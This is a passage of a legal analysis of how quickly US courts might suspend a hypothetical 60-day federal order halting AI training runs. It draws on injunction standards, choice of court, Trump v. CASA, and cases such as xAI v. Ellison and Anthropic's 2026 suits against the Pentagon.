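**Balance of hardships and public interest.** These two conditions merge when the government is the defendant, because it represents the public. A claim of catastrophe would matter most here. E loses two weeks if the judge wrongly refuses a TRO, but wrongly granting one could lead to harm that is much worse and impossible to undo. A judge could therefore prefer to risk wrongly refusing the TRO, even if they thought the danger quite unlikely.

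The government might win at this stage without showing that its order was lawful. In *Winter*, the justices lifted two restrictions on the Navy's sonar exercises without deciding whether the Navy had broken environmental law, because they thought the public interest in training sailors was enough. The developers would answer that the public has no interest in unlawful orders, an argument judges often accept when an order looks clearly unlawful. A judge's view of the first part of the four-part test would therefore probably affect the last two.

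### National-security claims and secret evidence

The *Winter* majority deferred heavily to the professional judgment of military officers. Several of the Navy's most senior officers had sworn that crews could not train realistically under the restrictions, and Chief Justice Roberts criticised the lower courts for dismissing those predictions as speculative. He reasoned that predictions about the effect of an injunction are nearly always uncertain, because nobody has yet worked under it. Officials defending a halt could similarly argue that their predictions are uncertain because nobody has yet seen what the next model would do.

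But the opinion also notes that military interests do not always prevail. The officers were judging their own ships and crews, and they gave specific reasons. A Commerce Department official who wanted to stop a private training run would be judging a technology that the developer probably understood better. Courts would have less reason to assume the official was right.

Judges have blocked several measures the government defended on national-security grounds. On 18 September 2020 the Commerce Department announced restrictions that would have removed two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok and WeChat, from American app stores. A judge in San Francisco suspended the WeChat restrictions the next day. She accepted that China's activities raised serious security concerns but saw little evidence that banning the app for every American user would address them. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington suspended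 the ban on TikTok downloads nine days after the announcement, mainly because he thought it probably violated IEEPA's exceptions for information and personal communications.

The offshore wind cases are a closer match for the example order. On 22 December 2025 the Interior Department suspended construction for 90 days at five wind farms off the East Coast, citing classified Defense Department reports of risks to national security. The developers sued in Washington, D.C., Virginia and Massachusetts, and won preliminary injunctions for all five projects between 12 January and 2 February 2026. One weakness in the government's position was that turbines interfere with radar when they operate, but the order stopped their construction. The developers also held federal permits granted after years of review, including by the military. A training run has no such permit, so an AI developer could not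 accuse the government of reversing its own considered decision.

The government can usually show classified evidence to the judge privately, without letting the developer or its lawyers see it, and IEEPA explicitly permits this. Federal judges do not need a security clearance, but their clerks do, and an official may have to bring the documents to a secure room, which could take a day or two in a small courthouse. Secret evidence can help the government if it is specific, but it can also make the judge uneasy about relying on evidence the developer cannot answer. When the Supreme Court upheld the later law against TikTok in January 2025, it relied only on the public record.

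A judge would probably defer to the government most over the first weekend, when waiting harms the developer least and the judge has had no time to test the government's account. The judge would defer less as the days passed and officials had time to explain themselves. A letter that gave no reasons, like the one Anthropic received in June, would be hard to defend at a hearing two weeks later. The government would have a much better chance with a sworn statement from a named expert explaining what the model might do, why 60 days would help, and why the compute limit was set where it was.

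### xAI v. Ellison

In July 2026, the AI developer xAI sought emergency relief from a Minnesota ban on AI tools that produce realistic fake nude images of identifiable people. The state had enacted the ban on 7 May, to take effect on 1 August, and companies could face penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool generates images, sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment. It asked for a TRO on 29 July.

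Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI's request on 31 July. In his two-page *Order* (Frank, 2026), he wrote that the timing of xAI's motion suggested the harm was not immediate, because xAI had filed it nearly three months after the governor signed the law and only three days before the law took effect. He had told the two sides to try to agree on keeping things as they were while he heard the case on a normal schedule. They could not agree, so he set a hearing for 19 August.

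The Minnesota Attorney General's Office emphasized this delay in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026), noting that a ban on prediction markets was due to begin on the same day. Opponents of that ban had sued between 19 May and 3 June, early enough for both sides to argue fully before August. Colorado's case shows how much easier it is to pause enforcement before a law takes effect. On 27 April, two months before Colorado's AI law was due to start, a judge barred the state from enforcing it until after a ruling on xAI's motion for an injunction, according to NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law* (2026).

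Frank also refused the preliminary injunction on 4 September. He wrote that a company that genuinely feared irreparable harm would have acted faster, and that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that he called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later.

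xAI's own compliance also hurt its motion. By the time of the ruling the company had disabled the banned feature for users in Minnesota, and the court found that it had not shown that large penalties or other losses were likely soon, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*. A developer that obeyed a halt order would not face the same problem, because stopping the run is itself the injury.

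xAI appealed on the day it lost. On Friday 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Minnesota, granted an injunction that suspended enforcement during the appeal, as MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. We therefore can't tell whether the judges rejected Frank's reasoning about delay or thought that the free-speech claim was strong enough to outweigh it.

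The law had been in force for 62 days when xAI won its injunction. A 60-day order would have expired two days earlier.

The objection about delay would barely apply to the example order. Judges measure delay from the time a plaintiff could reasonably have sued, and Developers A to E would learn of their order at 6 p.m. on Friday and could ask for relief on Saturday. By contrast, xAI knew the text of the law in May. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit upheld a refusal to suspend Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes for a state legislator who had waited 16 months (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026).

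Public warnings before the order would make little difference. If officials had threatened a halt for a month, the government might argue that the developers should have sued earlier, but courts generally refuse to rule on orders that officials have not issued and might never issue. Delay would count against the developers only if they waited to sue after being served with the order, and even then a short wait might not defeat their request. In 2025, the Danish energy company Ørsted and its partner waited 13 days to sue over an order stopping work on their Revolution Wind project, and the judge still found irreparable harm.

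### How long courts have taken

The table counts days from the government's announcement of a measure. An effective block is the first court order that released at least some of the plaintiffs from the measure's main restrictions.

| Measure | Announced | First interim ruling | First effective block | From suit to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf drilling moratorium | 28 May 2010 | Day 25 | Day 25 | 15 days |
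| First travel ban | 27 January 2017 | Day 1, for people already detained | Day 7 | 4 days |
| WeChat restrictions | 18 September 2020 | Day 1 | Day 1 | 29 days; users sued before the announcement |
| TikTok download ban | 18 September 2020 | Day 9 | Day 9 | 9 days |
| Revolution Wind, first order | 22 August 2025 | Day 31 | Day 31 | 18 days |
| Revolution Wind, second order | 22 December 2025 | Day 21 | Day 21 | About 11 days |
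| Sunrise Wind, same December order | 22 December 2025 | Day 42 | Day 42 | About 27 days |
| Minnesota nudification ban (state law) | 7 May 2026 | Day 85, refused | Day 148 | 67 days |

The two app cases were slower than they appear when counted from the Commerce Department's announcement of the details. President Trump had signed executive orders against both apps six weeks earlier, on 6 August 2020, which gave the companies and users time to prepare. The courts protected WeChat's users 44 days after those orders and TikTok 52 days after them. The developers in the example would have no advance warning.

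Some of the delay in the slower cases came from plaintiffs taking time to sue. The drilling companies' suppliers waited 10 days, and Revolution Wind's owners waited 13. A developer losing millions of dollars a day could shorten this wait to a weekend if it had lawyers ready.

The drilling moratorium is also useful because it responded to a real disaster. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to new deepwater drilling. Companies that supplied ships and services to the drillers sued. Judge Martin Feldman held a hearing two weeks later and suspended the moratorium the next day, while oil was still flowing, because the department had not justified such a broad halt. He was troubled that the department had claimed in its report that experts had reviewed its recommendations, when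 eight of them had publicly disagreed with a blanket halt.

But the injunction did not get the rigs working again. On 23 June, the day after Feldman ruled, the Interior Secretary told his staff to stop enforcing the moratorium, in *Immediate Prohibition from Enforcing the Moratorium on Drilling New Deepwater Wells* (Salazar, 2010). He had already announced that he would issue a new one with fuller reasons, and he did so on 12 July. Drillers had little incentive to restart expensive work in the 20 days between the ruling and the new moratorium. AI developers could resume much more easily from a saved copy of the model, so the government would have to reissue its order faster. It would probably try, since its lawyers would learn from the ruling which parts of the first order to fix.

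The table includes only well-known disputes in which a challenger eventually won interim relief, so it cannot show how likely a court is to block an order. It leaves out orders that nobody challenged and orders that survived. For example, Kaspersky, a Russian software company, sued over a 2017 order that removed its products from federal agencies' computers, and lost in 2018 without getting interim relief. The choice of cases also affects the range. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi won an injunction against a Pentagon blacklisting in March 2021, 57 days after the announcement, and including it would raise the upper end by more than two weeks.

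The seven federal rows come from only five government decisions, and they run from 1 to 42 days, with a median of 21. The steel companies in 1952 also waited 21 days. The sample is too small and selective for a precise forecast, but it suggests a rough timeline. If the developers sued over the first weekend, they would probably have a ruling on a TRO by early the next week. If the judge denied the TRO but later granted a preliminary injunction, the injunction would most likely come two to five weeks after the halt order. The halt would then have run for between a quarter and a little over half of its 60 days before any district court released a developer.

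## Which court hears the challenge

Developers could challenge most halt orders in a district court, where a single judge can act over the first weekend. They would also have some choice of district. But a few federal laws send certain disputes directly to a particular court, and in March 2026 one of these laws forced Anthropic to litigate against the Pentagon in two courts at once.

### Where a developer may sue

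Under 28 U.S.C. 1391(e), a company suing a federal agency or official can file in any of several districts. It can file where a defendant resides, which for a cabinet secretary means Washington, D.C., or where a substantial part of the events took place or much of the property in dispute is located. Unless the case involves land or buildings, the company can also file in the district where it has its principal place of business.

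Developers A to D can therefore sue in northern California, E can sue in its home district in Texas, and all five can sue in Washington. A data centre may add another option. If A trains on chips in Tennessee, it can argue that the halt takes place there. Judges disagree about this, because some consider where officials made a decision and others consider where people feel its effects. The disagreement could matter a good deal for a company like OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco but uses a very large data centre in Abilene, Texas.

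The Californian firms, A to D, could perhaps sue in Texas even without a data centre there. Most courts require only one of several plaintiffs to live in the district, so A to D could join E's lawsuit, although the judge might later separate their claims from E's.

The choice of court affects how strong a case the developers need, since the Ninth Circuit's test for an injunction is easier to meet than the Fifth's. It also affects which judges they get. Lawyers who challenge a president's policies usually look for a court where presidents of the other party appointed most of the judges. But a halt order would not divide judges along the usual lines. A Texas judge who distrusts regulation might also be reluctant to overrule a Republican president on national security, so E's home court is not obviously the most favorable one.

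The choice of court may hardly matter if the government's reasons are weak enough. The offshore wind developers, for example, won in all three places where they sued.

The differences in speed between courts are probably smaller. Judges in Washington hear more emergency suits against agencies than most judges do, and they have secure rooms for classified evidence nearby. But a judge elsewhere can also hold a hearing by video on a Saturday.

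### How a case gets its judge

The courts in Northern California and Washington assign most cases at random among many judges. Courts usually group related lawsuits, so if one firm sues on Friday night and another sues on Saturday, the same judge will probably hear both cases. The Californian firms would therefore not get four chances at a sympathetic judge by filing four separate lawsuits in San Francisco.

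Some Texas districts divide cases by courthouse instead. In Amarillo, Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk has heard nearly all the civil cases for years. If E were based in Dallas, which is in the same district, its lawyers could file in Amarillo and know on Friday evening who would probably read their motion. In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, recommended random assignment across the whole district for lawsuits that seek to block government policies. The recommendation was not binding, and the district's chief judge declined to adopt it. Choosing the judge would save E only a few hours, but it could greatly improve E's chance of winning a TRO.

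### Laws that take the choice away

Of the four instruments most likely to support a halt, only section 706 of the Communications Act could easily send a challenge straight to an appeals court. If the Federal Communications Commission carried out the President's order, the Hobbs Act would probably require A, B, C and D to file in the Ninth Circuit or the D.C. Circuit, and E to file in the Fifth Circuit or the D.C. Circuit. The DPA provides no such route, so a challenge to an order under it would begin in a district court, as would a constitutional challenge to an "is informed" letter.

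Under direct review, the challenge goes straight to an appeals court, so there is no trial judge to issue the usual temporary restraining order. The developers would instead ask three appeals judges for a stay, normally after first asking the agency to suspend its own order. Congress can require that challenges go to a single appeals court, as it did in the 2024 TikTok law, which named the D.C. Circuit.

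The Court of International Trade, in New York, has exclusive jurisdiction over most disputes about tariffs and import restrictions, which is why the challenge to President Trump's emergency tariffs belonged there. A ban on training is not an import restriction. But if officials also banned imports of AI chips, the developers might have to challenge the import ban in that court and the training ban in another.

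A developer that wants money has to go to a third specialised court, the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. It hears most claims against the government for more than $10,000, including claims that the government has taken private property without paying for it. The court could not ordinarily suspend a halt order. Another statute, 28 U.S.C. 1500, bars it from hearing a claim while the same plaintiff has a lawsuit over essentially the same facts pending in another court. A developer would therefore want to get its chips running first and seek compensation later, which it would usually have six years to do.

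After a judge blocks a government action, government lawyers can still argue that the case belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. In March 2025 a judge in Massachusetts ordered the Education Department to restore some teacher-training grants. The Supreme Court suspended his order 25 days later, partly because it thought the dispute was probably about money owed under contracts and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. This argument would be weak against an AI developer that had no contract with the government, but stronger if the developer had signed an agreement giving officials the power to halt training.

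### The circuit lottery

When several companies challenge the same agency order in different appeals courts, a lottery can decide which court hears the case. Under 28 U.S.C. 2112, the lottery applies if challengers file in at least two appeals courts within ten days of the order and send the agency copies in time. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges, then picks one of those courts at random. Each court has one entry, regardless of how many petitions it received. Before the draw, any of those courts may suspend the order, but the chosen court can lift the suspension.

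The best-known recent draw concerned Covid vaccines. On Friday 5 November 2021, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, published an emergency rule. It required employers with at least 100 workers to make sure their staff were vaccinated or tested weekly. Challengers filed in all 12 regional appeals courts.

The Fifth Circuit suspended the rule on a Saturday, one day after publication, and confirmed the suspension on 12 November. The lottery on 16 November assigned the case to the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. A divided panel there lifted the suspension on 17 December. The Supreme Court heard arguments on 7 January 2022 and suspended the rule again on 13 January.

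The Fifth Circuit issued its stay overnight. The lottery took only 11 days, but the Sixth Circuit then needed another 31 to lift the stay. On the same calendar, developers under the example 60-day order could train from the first day until day 42 and would then have to stop for the last 18 days. The Supreme Court's decision came 69 days after publication, when the order would already have expired.

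The comparison is a little unfair to the government. Employers had about a month before the vaccine rule required anything of them, so the Sixth Circuit had less reason to hurry than it would with an order that officials had justified by an immediate danger. But the vaccine case shows that direct review can start quickly. The Fifth Circuit acted as fast as any trial judge could have, without a TRO.

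If the Hobbs Act applied to the example order and the firms filed in the Ninth, Fifth and D.C. Circuits, a lottery would give each court a one-in-three chance of getting the case. Challenges to a DPA order would go to the district courts, which have no similar lottery for lawsuits filed in more than one court.

### Anthropic's two lawsuits

In a contract dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. President Trump announced on social media at 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February 2026 that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth told defence contractors to stop doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the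 military. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of its contracts.

He used two statutes, and challenges to the two designations go to different courts. Anthropic could challenge the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, along with the two announcements, in a district court. The other designation rested on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing, and Congress assigned challenges under that law to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed in both courts on Monday 9 March.

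| | Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Lawsuit filed | 9 March | 9 March |
| Request for interim relief | 9 March | 11 March |
| Ruling on that request | 26 March: granted, effective 2 April | 8 April: refused |
| Final ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government |
| Days from filing to interim ruling | 17 | 30 |
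| Days from filing to final ruling | 171 | 200 |

In the faster case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the clerk assigned Judge Rita Lin on the day Anthropic filed, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Anthropic had asked for a temporary restraining order and attached sworn statements from five witnesses. Lin met the lawyers by video for 21 minutes the next afternoon. Instead of ruling on the restraining order, she scheduled a preliminary injunction hearing for 24 March and gave the government a week to respond.

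Two days after the hearing, Lin granted the injunction. She thought Anthropic was likely to show that the government had punished it for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She delayed her order for seven days to let the government ask the Ninth Circuit for an emergency stay. The government appealed on the seventh day, and the injunction took effect. If a developer sued within hours of the example order and its case followed the same timetable, it could resume training on day 24, when 40 per cent of the halt had passed.

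An injunction was easier to grant in this case than it would be in a challenge to a training halt, because the Pentagon could protect itself by lawful means even while it was losing in court. As Lin (2026) wrote in the order, the Pentagon remained free to stop using Claude and move to other suppliers. A judge who suspended a training halt would be allowing the training that officials said was dangerous.

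In Washington, three appeals judges refused to suspend the other designation. In their order of 8 April, they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable financial harm and that it had raised substantial legal challenges, but they did not decide whether those challenges were likely to succeed. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of a court managing how the military obtained AI during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly, with oral argument on 19 May.

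This is a discouraging precedent for the developers, because the judges accepted much of what a company has to show and still ruled for the government. A halt order would hurt a developer more than losing some Pentagon business hurt Anthropic, but the government would also claim a much greater danger. The developers' best reply might be that blocking the order would not interfere with the military, since the government would be regulating private training runs rather than choosing its own suppliers.

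The judges also asked both sides to address whether the D.C. Circuit had jurisdiction. The government had suggested that the review statute didn't let the court grant a stay, and the judges left that question open. A month into its emergency case, Anthropic still didn't know whether it was in the right court or whether that court could grant a stay.

The final rulings also went in opposite directions. Lin held a hearing on 30 July (Parloff, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026) and found in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, failed to give the company a hearing before acting, and misused section 3252. She refused the government even a short administrative stay (National Law Review, *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, 2026). In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

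The courts ruled differently partly because the statutes differ. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, section 3252 requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while section 4713 covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motives. The courts also disagreed about what had happened. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit majority found no causal connection between Anthropic's speech and the designation, and thought Hegseth was responding to failed contract talks.

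Both cases were still open in late November 2026. The Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal in April because the D.C. Circuit case might narrow the questions it had to answer (MLex, *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost there. The government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

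In the meantime, Anthropic has won one case but remains shut out of Pentagon work. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government "only had to win once". Officials planning a halt could likewise issue one order under the DPA and another through the Federal Communications Commission. A developer would then need relief from both a district court and an appeals court before it could train. However, each order would need its own plausible legal basis, and section 706 is a poor fit for a data centre.

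### If the firms sue in different places

Suppose A to D sue in San Francisco and lose, while E sues in Texas and wins an injunction that protects only itself. The courts disagree about the law, but the government can obey both rulings by leaving E alone and enforcing the order against the others. E can resume training at once, while A to D still can't train but can cite the Texas ruling in their appeal.

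It is rarer for two courts to issue directly contradictory orders, and a higher court must then resolve the conflict. On 7 April 2023, Judge Kacsmaryk in Texas suspended federal approval of the abortion drug mifepristone. Less than an hour later, a judge in Washington State ordered the government to keep the drug available in 17 states and the District of Columbia. The Supreme Court ended the immediate conflict after 14 days by suspending the Texas ruling. A halt order could lead to a similar conflict only if one court blocked it and another ordered the government to enforce it, which seems unlikely.

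Suing in several places improves the chance that at least one developer gets early relief. Suppose judges in San Francisco, Texas and Washington each have a 30 per cent chance of granting a TRO. If their decisions were independent, the chance of at least one TRO would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. The true figure would be lower, because the judges would see much the same evidence, but filing in several courts would still help the developers as a group. It would help an individual firm less, because courts rarely let a plaintiff bring the same claim in several places at once.

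The government could try to gather the cases in one court. Under the first-filed rule, a judge may pause or dismiss a case that largely overlaps with one filed earlier elsewhere, or send it to the first court. If A files in San Francisco at 8 p.m. and E files in Texas at 9 p.m., government lawyers could ask the Texas judge to defer to the San Francisco court. E would answer that it is a different company with its own order and losses. The judge has discretion over whether to apply the rule, so E might well keep its case in Texas.

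The government could also ask to transfer the case to a more convenient district, probably Washington, D.C. Such a request is harder to win when a company has sued in its home district. It could still take up time, especially in Texas, because the Fifth Circuit has told trial judges to give transfer motions top priority.

In a 2024 dispute over credit-card late fees, an argument about which court should hear the case delayed the ruling. Business groups sued in Fort Worth on 7 March to block a federal cap on the fees. On 28 March the judge sent the case to Washington without ruling on an injunction. The Fifth Circuit reversed the transfer eight days later, on 5 April, and the judge granted the injunction on 10 May, 64 days after the groups sued. The cap was not due to begin until 14 May, so nobody was losing money yet. A court would surely move faster if 100,000 chips were standing idle.

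In an urgent case, a judge could probably decide a first-filed or transfer motion in two or three days. If the judge granted it, the developers might lose another week while a new judge read the papers and a higher court considered whether to intervene. On an ordinary schedule the delay would be far longer, because the federal court in northern California normally requires 35 days' notice before a hearing on a motion. The developers would ask for a short TRO to block the order while the courts decided where the case belonged. Without one, each day of delay would prolong the halt, so the government would have an incentive to file these motions even if it expected to lose them.

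A pause in an appeal can favour whichever side is ahead when it begins. The Ninth Circuit's decision to wait for the D.C. Circuit left Lin's injunction in force for months. If an appeals court paused a case that a developer had lost in the district court, a 60-day order could easily expire before the judges resumed the case.

### Could the government file first?

The government can sue too, and the DPA's enforcement section lets it file a civil suit in any district where a company resides or does business, or where a violation takes place. At 6:01 p.m. on Friday, government lawyers could file in eastern Virginia, which has many data centres and a court known for speed, and ask a judge to declare the example order lawful. If A sued in San Francisco an hour later, the government could invoke the first-filed rule.

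Suing first to choose the court would probably not work well for the government. Federal courts decide only real disputes, so a developer that had promised to obey would have a good argument that there was nothing yet to decide. The first-filed rule usually favors the court that received the first suit, but judges make an exception when someone rushes to court just to deprive an opponent of its choice of court.

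The Trump administration tried something close to this in 2025. On 27 March the President signed an order ending collective bargaining at many federal agencies, and the same night the government sued union organisations in Waco, Texas, asking for a ruling that it could cancel their contracts. It filed a similar suit in Kentucky. A union that sued in Washington a few days later won a preliminary injunction on 25 April, before either of the government's chosen courts had ruled. Judges dismissed the Kentucky suit in May and the Texas suit in July because the government had not shown an injury that entitled it to sue.

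The government would have a much better case against a developer that openly refused to stop training, because the violation would give the court a real dispute to decide. If the developer was obeying the order, filing first would mainly risk an earlier ruling that the order was unlawful.

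## Who is protected by an injunction after Trump v. CASA

If developer A persuades a judge to block the example order, developers B to E may still have to keep their chips idle. Before the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* in the summer of 2025, one district judge could have protected all five developers by barring the government from enforcing the order against anyone. The decision took away most of that power. Judges still have other ways to protect people who did not sue, and at least one is just as quick.

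### What the Supreme Court held

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an order denying citizenship to many children born in the United States to parents who were there unlawfully or temporarily. Judges in Maryland, Massachusetts and Washington State each issued an injunction barring the government from applying the order to anyone. The government asked the Supreme Court to limit the injunctions to the people, organisations and states that had sued. It did not ask the Court to decide whether the order was lawful.

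On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the government. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that universal injunctions "likely exceed the equitable authority that Congress has granted to federal courts".

Barrett's argument is historical. Federal judges get their general power to issue injunctions from the Judiciary Act of 1789, which lets them hear "suits in equity". Equity was the part of English law in which the Lord Chancellor's court gave remedies that the ordinary courts could not. Under a 1999 precedent, the act allows only remedies comparable to those the Chancellor's court gave in 1789. Barrett found that the Chancellor's orders generally protected only the people who had brought the case, and that nothing like a universal injunction appeared in America for more than a century after the act.

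In 1963, in one of the earliest injunctions to protect companies that were not parties to the case, the federal appeals court in Washington stopped the Labor Secretary from enforcing a minimum-wage decision against any manufacturer in the electric motor industry, although only some had sued. Under *CASA*, a judge could no longer rely on the Judiciary Act to protect AI developers that had not sued.

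The plaintiffs had also argued that a court may do whatever is necessary to give them "complete relief". Barrett accepted the principle but read it narrowly. If someone sues a neighbour over loud music, the judge has to order the neighbour to turn it down, which also benefits everyone else on the street, but only the person who sued can go back to court if the music starts again. For a pregnant woman who challenged the citizenship order, complete relief meant protecting her own child, and protecting other people's children would not make her relief more complete. A judge may give less than complete relief, but not more.

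These limits concern who gets protection, not where. If a judge in San Francisco protects A, then A can train in Tennessee as well.

The Court did not decide whether the Constitution itself forbids universal injunctions, whether the APA lets judges set aside an agency's action for everyone, or how far states and organisations can sue on behalf of other people. It sent the three cases back to the lower courts to work out how much protection the states needed.

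### The dissents and the majority's answer

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, objected that the ruling makes constitutional rights "meaningful in name only" for people who have not sued. She argued that equity had always been flexible. English judges had used a procedure called a bill of peace to settle disputes for whole communities, and some American courts had blocked an unlawful tax for everyone after a single taxpayer sued. In a separate dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson called the decision an "existential threat to the rule of law".

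Barrett answered that a bill of peace covered a small, cohesive group and bound all its members whether they won or lost. She therefore saw the class action as its modern descendant, and class actions have strict requirements that a universal injunction lets plaintiffs skip. When the executive breaks the law, she wrote, "the answer is not for the court to exceed its power, too". She thought the practical arguments on both sides were irrelevant because Congress had never given judges the power to issue universal injunctions.

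Even Sotomayor's view might not have helped B to E much. She accepted that judges may have good reasons to refuse universal relief in a typical case, where people can reasonably disagree about the law and nobody faces extraordinary harm. Lawyers disagree about the DPA's reach, and the harm from an idle training run is commercial. Even before *CASA*, a cautious judge might have protected only the developers that sued.

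Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, expected the ruling to matter mostly in what he called "the interim before the interim", the few weeks before the Supreme Court decides whether the government may enforce a major policy during the litigation. Uneven enforcement for a few weeks hardly matters when a policy is meant to last years, but a 60-day order could be mostly over by then.

### What judges have done since

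Judges still issue universal injunctions, but far less often than before the ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) found 34 cases with such injunctions in the five months before the decision and 16 in the year after it. In almost all of the 16, the judge considered *CASA* and concluded that no narrower order would give the plaintiffs complete relief.

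Of the 34 older injunctions, 14 were still in force a year later. Courts had narrowed two to protect only the plaintiffs and had thrown out five, only one of them even partly because of *CASA*.

The fall from 34 to 16 probably overstates how much protection people lost. The count leaves out class actions and most relief under the APA, the two routes plaintiffs' lawyers turned to. The President was also signing fewer executive orders by then.

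Two law professors whose historical research was cited by justices on opposite sides of the case agree that courts can still grant a good deal of broad relief. Samuel Bray, whose work Barrett relied on, told The Washington Times (2025) that the focus had shifted to class actions and vacatur. Mila Sohoni, whom Sotomayor cited, argues similarly in *In CASA You Missed It* (Sohoni, 2026) and accuses the administration of greatly overstating the decision's reach.

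### Suspending the order itself

The developers' quickest way around *CASA* is a stay under section 705 of the APA, which suspends the order itself and may leave nothing to enforce against anyone. According to *An Overlooked Footnote in Trump v. CASA* (2026), judges apply the same test as for a preliminary injunction, but the relief is not limited to the plaintiffs. A stay need not take longer than an injunction, because A's lawyers can ask for both in one motion and the judge can decide both at one hearing.

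The example order is already in force when A sues, so a judge could no longer postpone its effective date. But section 705 also lets courts "preserve status or rights" while a case continues, which should be enough for a judge to pause the order.

The American Hospital Association, a trade association, used this route in Maine. It and others sued in December 2025 to stop a federal drug-rebate programme due to start on 1 January. The government argued that *CASA* limited any relief to the plaintiffs. Chief Judge Lance Walker disagreed and on 29 December blocked the programme for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief*.

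Other judges may not follow him. Arnold & Porter's *Challenging Federal Government Actions After Trump v. CASA* (2025) reports that one court recently applied *CASA*'s limits to section 705 stays, reasoning that the same test applies to stays and injunctions. The law firm thinks there are strong arguments for universal stays, but it counts Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett as leaning against universal vacatur and Kavanaugh as in favour. Chief Justice Roberts called the government's position "fairly radical" at a 2022 hearing, according to the National Law Review's *Universal Vacatur in Transition*.

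Vacatur comes at the end of a case, too late to matter for a 60-day order. But the dispute over whom it protects still affects the first weeks, because a judge would struggle to justify a temporary order that protects everyone if a final judgment can protect only the plaintiffs. For now, most courts seem to favour the view that vacatur protects everyone. In the summer of 2026 a judge in Massachusetts set aside a $100,000 fee on new visas for skilled workers and refused to limit his ruling to the people who had sued, according to CBS News' *1 year after Supreme Court limited use of nationwide injunctions* (2026).

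The government could make section 705 much less useful to developers by issuing a separate order to each one. If the Commerce Secretary signs one order naming five developers, a stay of that order frees all five, but if each developer has its own order, a judge hearing one developer's case can suspend only that developer's order. The Interior Department did something like this with the offshore wind farms in December 2025. It wrote to each developer separately, and each had to win its own injunction.

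Officials could also choose an instrument that the APA does not cover, such as an "is informed" letter or a presidential order. The developers would then need an ordinary injunction, to which *CASA* applies in full. Arnold & Porter expects the decision to matter most for presidential orders that take effect without further steps by an agency. The developers could still challenge an agency's enforcement of most halt orders, though they might lose days arguing about whether the enforcement counts as agency action.

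### Class actions

In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The judge must first certify the class, which normally takes months of argument. Since *CASA*, judges have often certified a class provisionally, for the sole purpose of deciding on interim relief, and left the full analysis until later.

In the best-known example, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a new suit against the citizenship order in New Hampshire within hours of the Supreme Court's decision. On 10 July 2025, 13 days later, Judge Joseph Laplante provisionally certified a class of the affected children and barred the government from applying the order to any of them (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). The citizenship order never took effect anywhere, and the Supreme Court struck it down a year later.

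A court can move even faster if it skips certification. In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*, Venezuelan men in Texas sued on 16 April 2025 to stop the government from deporting them under an 18th-century wartime law. Early on 19 April, the Supreme Court barred the government from deporting anyone in the proposed class. No judge had certified the class, even provisionally, according to SCOTUSblog. But the men could have been on a plane within hours, and some might never have been able to come back. A developer with a saved copy of its model could not show such drastic harm.

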